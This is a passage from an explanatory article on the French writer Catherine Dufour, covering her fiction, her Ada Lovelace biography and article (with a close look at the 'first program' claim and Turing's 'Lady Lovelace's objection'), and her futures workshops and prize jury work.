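She also rewrote other people's stories, much as she had done with Snow White, drawing on *Peter Pan*, *Alice in Wonderland* and Matheson's *I Am Legend*. In Matheson's novel, the last man in a world of vampires finally understands that he is the monster in their legends. Dufour's title, "Je ne suis pas une légende" ("I am not a legend"), negates Matheson's.

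"Pâles mâles" ("Pale Males"), a story in *L'Arithmétique terrible de la misère* (2020), is about work. It first came out in 2017 in *Au bal des actifs*, an anthology about the future of employment. *Actifs* is the French term for people who have a job or are looking for one, and Dufour seems to have named her later ghost novel, *Au bal des absents*, in reply to the anthology's title.

Critics generally describe the two collections as pessimistic and caustic, and see them as proof that she can write in any genre of the *imaginaire*. Vas-Deyres had already made a similar point in 2015. The title of her piece on Dufour for the radio station France Culture placed Dufour's science fiction at a crossroads where genres mix.

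### Back to science fiction, on the Moon

Dufour's next science fiction novel, *Les Champs de la Lune* ("The Fields of the Moon"), came fifteen years after *Outrage et rébellion*. Robert Laffont published it in 2024, and it reportedly follows a woman who runs a farm under a dome on the Moon.

The novel does not appear in BDFI's *Récompenses décernées l'année 2024*, a list of that year's prizewinners. Prizes usually go to books from the year before, so its absence isn't evidence of a poor reception. Claire Garand's *Paideia* won the Rosny for best novel, and Chris Vuklisevic's *Du thé pour les fantômes* won the Grand Prix for a novel in French. Dufour was on the Grand Prix jury.

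## What has she written and said about computing and the future?

Dufour's main work on computing is *Ada ou la beauté des nombres*, a 244-page biography of Ada Lovelace that Fayard published in 2019. Lovelace (1815–1852) was the daughter of the poet Lord Byron and became a countess by marriage. In 1843 she published an English translation of a French article by the Italian military engineer Luigi Menabrea. The article was about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that the mathematician Charles Babbage had designed but never managed to build. Lovelace added seven notes, lettered A to G, which together were longer than the article.

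Dufour's biography of Ada Lovelace seems to be the first full-length one written in French. The Bibliothèque nationale de France's reading list *Ada Lovelace (1815-1852)* (2021) presents it as the first in French, but the list also includes a 1990 French translation of Dorothy Stein's biography and a 31-page children's book from 1998.

Fayard's blurb for *Ada ou la beauté des nombres* makes a much bigger claim, that without Lovelace there would be no internet, no social networks and no conquest of space. Publishers usually write blurbs, so Dufour may not be responsible for this one. But she is nearly as bold in her November 2019 article, "ADA, loved coding".

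### Symbols and sums

The article begins with Byron, drunk on opium and brandy, shooting at the furniture in the next room as his daughter is born. At twenty-five, already a mother of three, she takes up mathematics. Within three years she is good enough to appreciate Babbage's calculator, and she wonders whether it could handle symbols as well as figures. She writes this idea up as Note G, which Dufour calls the world's first computer program.

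The part about symbols holds up well. Numbers in a machine can stand for things other than quantities. If 7 stands for a musical note, a machine that rearranges numbers can rearrange notes, and Lovelace thought the engine might compose music. She wrote that it "weaves algebraical patterns just as the Jacquard loom weaves flowers and leaves". Even Doron Swade, a Babbage specialist whom her critics like to cite, credits her with seeing this more clearly than Babbage did.

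But Dufour runs two things together. The loom and the music are in Note A. Note G contains a program for calculating Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that turn up in many formulas, including those for adding up powers of whole numbers. Each depends on the ones before it, which makes them tedious to work out by hand. In Lovelace's numbering, the rule is:

0 = A₀ + A₁B₁ + A₃B₃ + … + B₂ₙ₋₁

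The Bs are the Bernoulli numbers, and the As are fractions that the machine can work out from n. When n is 1, A₀ is −1/6, so B₁ must be 1/6. When n is 2, A₀ is −3/10 and A₁ is 2. That gives 0 = −3/10 + 2 × 1/6 + B₃, so B₃ is −1/30.

Lovelace's table does this for n = 4. It lists the operations in order, with the variables that supply the figures and the ones that receive the results. *Comment on* (Misa, 2022), a reply to a sceptical article by Herbert Bruderer, points out that the table has two nested loops, or groups of steps that the machine repeats. The machine goes through eleven steps for each further term, and within those it does the same four steps twice.

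### Was it the first program?

Ada Lovelace probably did not write the first computer program. *The first computer program* (Rojas, 2023) transcribes one that Babbage dated 4 August 1837, six years before her Notes. It solves two linear equations in two unknowns in thirteen steps. The first seven find x, the next three restore numbers that the machine had erased by reading them, and the last three find y. Babbage wrote 26 such examples between 1836 and 1841.

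These examples remained unpublished in Babbage's papers, so calling Note G the first *published* program is more defensible. Even that claim needs qualifying, because Menabrea's article already had simpler tables of operations. Dufour also quotes the American programming pioneer Grace Hopper, who said that Lovelace wrote the first loop. Babbage's program of August 1837 has no loop, which slightly supports Hopper's claim, but it is only one of the 26.

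It is harder to settle how much of Note G is Lovelace's own work. The historian Allan Bromley dismissed her for years because he presumed she didn't know enough mathematics. Misa thinks that judgement should change because of recent research on her letters to Augustus De Morgan, a leading mathematician who taught her by post. In *Ada Lovelace* (2019), Hollings, Martin and Rice count about sixty letters between Lovelace and De Morgan over eighteen months, during which she learned university-level calculus and showed a good eye for detail.

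Babbage's 1864 memoirs also support this. He wrote that he had offered to do the algebra for the Bernoulli numbers to save Lovelace the trouble, and that she sent it back because she had found a serious mistake. Misa concludes that the archives support her authorship of the step-by-step method. He still finds the label "first programmer" unhelpful, since nobody spoke of programming a computer until decades later.

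Dufour is least convincing when she describes Lovelace as alone with her goose quill, creating computing from nothing at a time without "the slightest trace of modernity". An editor's note to an online edition of Menabrea and Lovelace describes the Notes as the product of "close collaboration with Babbage". Fuegi and Francis (2003), in *Lovelace and Babbage and the creation of the 1843 notes*, stress that by the time she wrote them she had known Babbage for ten years, during which he developed the Analytical Engine.

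Ada Lovelace met Charles Babbage in June 1833, when she was seventeen, at a party in his house, according to *Untangling the Tale of Ada Lovelace* (Wolfram, 2015). A reader of Dufour's article could easily think that Lovelace discovered his machines in her mid-twenties. As for modernity, Britain had had a commercial railway since 1825, and Lovelace toured the northern mills with her mother in 1834 and admired the equipment.

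Dufour then connects Babbage to the present. His son Henry built some parts of the engine. In 1937 the American physicist Howard Aiken found one of these prototypes in an attic at Harvard and proposed that IBM build a machine from it, the Mark I. Dufour writes that all our computers descend from that one. This oversimplifies the history, since modern computers owe far more to the electronic machines of the 1940s.

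It also leaves Lovelace out, because Aiken found Babbage's gears and not her Notes. The Bibliothèque nationale de France dates the rediscovery of her work to the 1950s and mentions a 1953 reprint of the Notes. A few specialists had read them slightly earlier, but electronic computers were already running by then. On this evidence, Lovelace foresaw the computer but did not cause it to be invented.

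Dufour's account still seems to have reached teachers. *L'algorithme* (2024), a French paper on how to define algorithms in class, cites "Dufour, 2019" on Lovelace's program, presumably the biography or the article. It is more careful than Dufour, saying only that people consider this the first real program.

### Lady Lovelace's objection

Dufour also mentions that in 1950 the English mathematician Alan Turing, inspired by Lovelace, named one of his arguments "Lady Lovelace's objection". It was actually one of the objections he addressed while defending the idea that machines might one day think.

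In Note G, which *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints in full, Lovelace warned readers against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do whatever we know how to order it to perform. A program is a list of orders that somebody has to write. Even a Bernoulli number that nobody had calculated before would follow from a rule that people already knew.

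Turing had several replies, some better than others. He first agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had described the machine she knew about. She had no reason to think it could originate anything, but that doesn't prove that no machine could. Turing added that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough memory and speed it could imitate any digital machine that could originate something.

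He then responded to the claim that a machine can never do anything really new by asking how people could be certain that their own original work had not simply grown out of what they were taught. He rejected the claim that a machine can never surprise us, saying that machines surprised him all the time, often because he had been hasty in working out what they would do. He thought people wrongly assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences.

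The reply about surprise is the easiest to attack. A diner who adds up the bill wrongly will be surprised by the total, but the bill hasn't originated anything. In *Can 'Digital Computers' Be Surprised by Us?*, Delacroix would instead ask whether computers can be surprised by us, because that would require them to interpret what we do.

The University of Birmingham's *What got lost in translation when Alan Turing translated Ada Lovelace* treats Turing's idea of learning machines as a more promising answer. He suggested teaching a machine roughly as one teaches a child. Its behaviour would depend on what it had learned rather than just on a list of orders, and its teacher might not know quite what was going on inside. Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view.

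Dufour doesn't take sides on the objection. In her article, she mentions it as a sign that Lovelace was becoming known, without indicating that it concerns the limits of the machine.

### Careers for girls

Dufour had already written about women in technical jobs in her 2014 *Guide des métiers*. The book pairs women from the past and present to show girls that women have done a job before and still do it now. Its starting salaries are also part of the argument, because a woman who earns her own money doesn't have to live on somebody else's, as a princess does.

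In February 2014 she told *L'Étudiant*, a French magazine about studies and careers, that nobody cares whether Einstein had a nice bottom and children. Her article on Lovelace mentions the three children and the expensive, uncomfortable court dresses, but as obstacles Lovelace faced, along with a husband Dufour calls abusive. Wolfram, however, thought the husband decent, if somewhat stiff, and believes he talked Lovelace out of giving up mathematics for music and literature.

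Dufour attributes Lovelace's success to "a formidable effort of transcendence", which makes Lovelace a difficult model for a schoolgirl to follow. Lovelace also had a mother who had studied mathematics, private tutors and the friendship of Mary Somerville, a celebrated science writer. Hollings and colleagues explain that women of her time could learn advanced mathematics only through private study and informal access to libraries and scientific meetings. The careers guide is more useful here because it tells girls what to study.

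### Cutting the future out of the wreck

Dufour has also written about science fiction for the left-wing *Monde diplomatique*. In July 2017 it published her general article on the genre, "La SF a-t-elle de l'avenir ?" ("Does SF Have a Future?"). In May 2018, a few months after the American novelist Ursula K. Le Guin died, Dufour wrote about her in "Une pionnière sous les étoiles" ("A Pioneer under the Stars"). She also recommended science fiction for the summer holidays on France Culture radio in 2017, 2019 and 2021.

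Dufour co-founded the Zanzibar collective with Alain Damasio, Norbert Merjagnan and others, and L'Atalante dates her involvement from 2016. The collective's aim is to *désincarcérer le futur*. French speakers mostly use the verb for firefighters cutting someone out of a crashed car, though the usual English translation, "disincarcerate", suggests a prison. The rescue sense fits the headline of Dufour's interview in *Usbek & Rica*, a French magazine about the future, "Le futur a une gueule d'accident de voiture" ("The future looks like a car crash").

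In November 2020, she tried something similar with people who were not writers. *L'entreprise qui vient* ("The Company to Come") collects the results of two half-day workshops run by Université de la Pluralité, a network that uses fiction to explore possible futures. Twenty-five people from large companies, consultancies, public bodies and freelance networks worked in groups, each helped by a writer, and invented three companies set in 2035–2040. The organisers wanted them to drop the usual language about business.

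Dufour's group invented Equal!, a firm of "inequality undoers". It scores other companies on disability, gender, diversity and equal pay, and the law requires low scorers to take in its consultants. Companies can also trade "rights to exploit", much as real ones trade rights to pollute. For example, a company called Inequal scores −7 on disability and +4 on equal pay, while Franchisette scores +3 and −6. They can either pay fines to the state or trade and give Equal! ten per cent.

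The scheme is flawed because Equal! assigns the scores and also earns money from the bad ones. Activists from Extinction Rebellion eventually storm a meeting and drench the staff in pig's blood. The firm caps its trading profits, hires the activists' leaders as advisers and adopts a new slogan declaring that its goal is to make its own trade disappear. The story is hardly a serious forecast, but it is a sharp satire of consultancy, and some of its writers were consultants.

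Dufour wrote the closing story, "L'entreprise qui s'en va…" ("The Company That Goes Away"). Her narrator, Kat'Air'Ine, is the firm's professional taster. Dufour kept some of the workshop's material almost word for word, including a flying office that Kat'Air'Ine moors to a tree in the forest of Fontainebleau. The founders consider other trades suited to a ruined climate, such as fan-making and building on Siberian mud, before they settle on inequality as their business.

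The state then sends the firm to Mars to keep the first companies there equal. Kat'Air'Ine breaks two ribs at take-off, spends seven months in the dark and ends up in a concrete bunker that reminds her of a car park. The colonists are too busy staying alive to care about equality, so she discusses it with her personal AI, the only one interested. No statement by Dufour herself about artificial intelligence has been found. Neither this character nor OpenAgenda's list of the themes in her fiction, which includes AI, shows her own views on it.

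By 2019 Dufour was also a part-time lecturer (*chargée de cours*) at Sciences Po, the Paris university best known for training politicians and senior officials. Its school of urban studies published an article about the work, titled "Nos étudiants imaginent le futur" ("Our Students Imagine the Future").

As a juror for the Grand Prix de l'Imaginaire, Dufour had a say in which books about the future get noticed. In 2024, File 770 reported, the prize for a foreign novel went to Kim Stanley Robinson's *The Ministry for the Future*, set in a near future of climate disaster. The non-fiction prize went to Rob Wilkins's biography of Terry Pratchett, in a French edition from L'Atalante, which also publishes Dufour. The jury decided together, so the results don't show how she voted.
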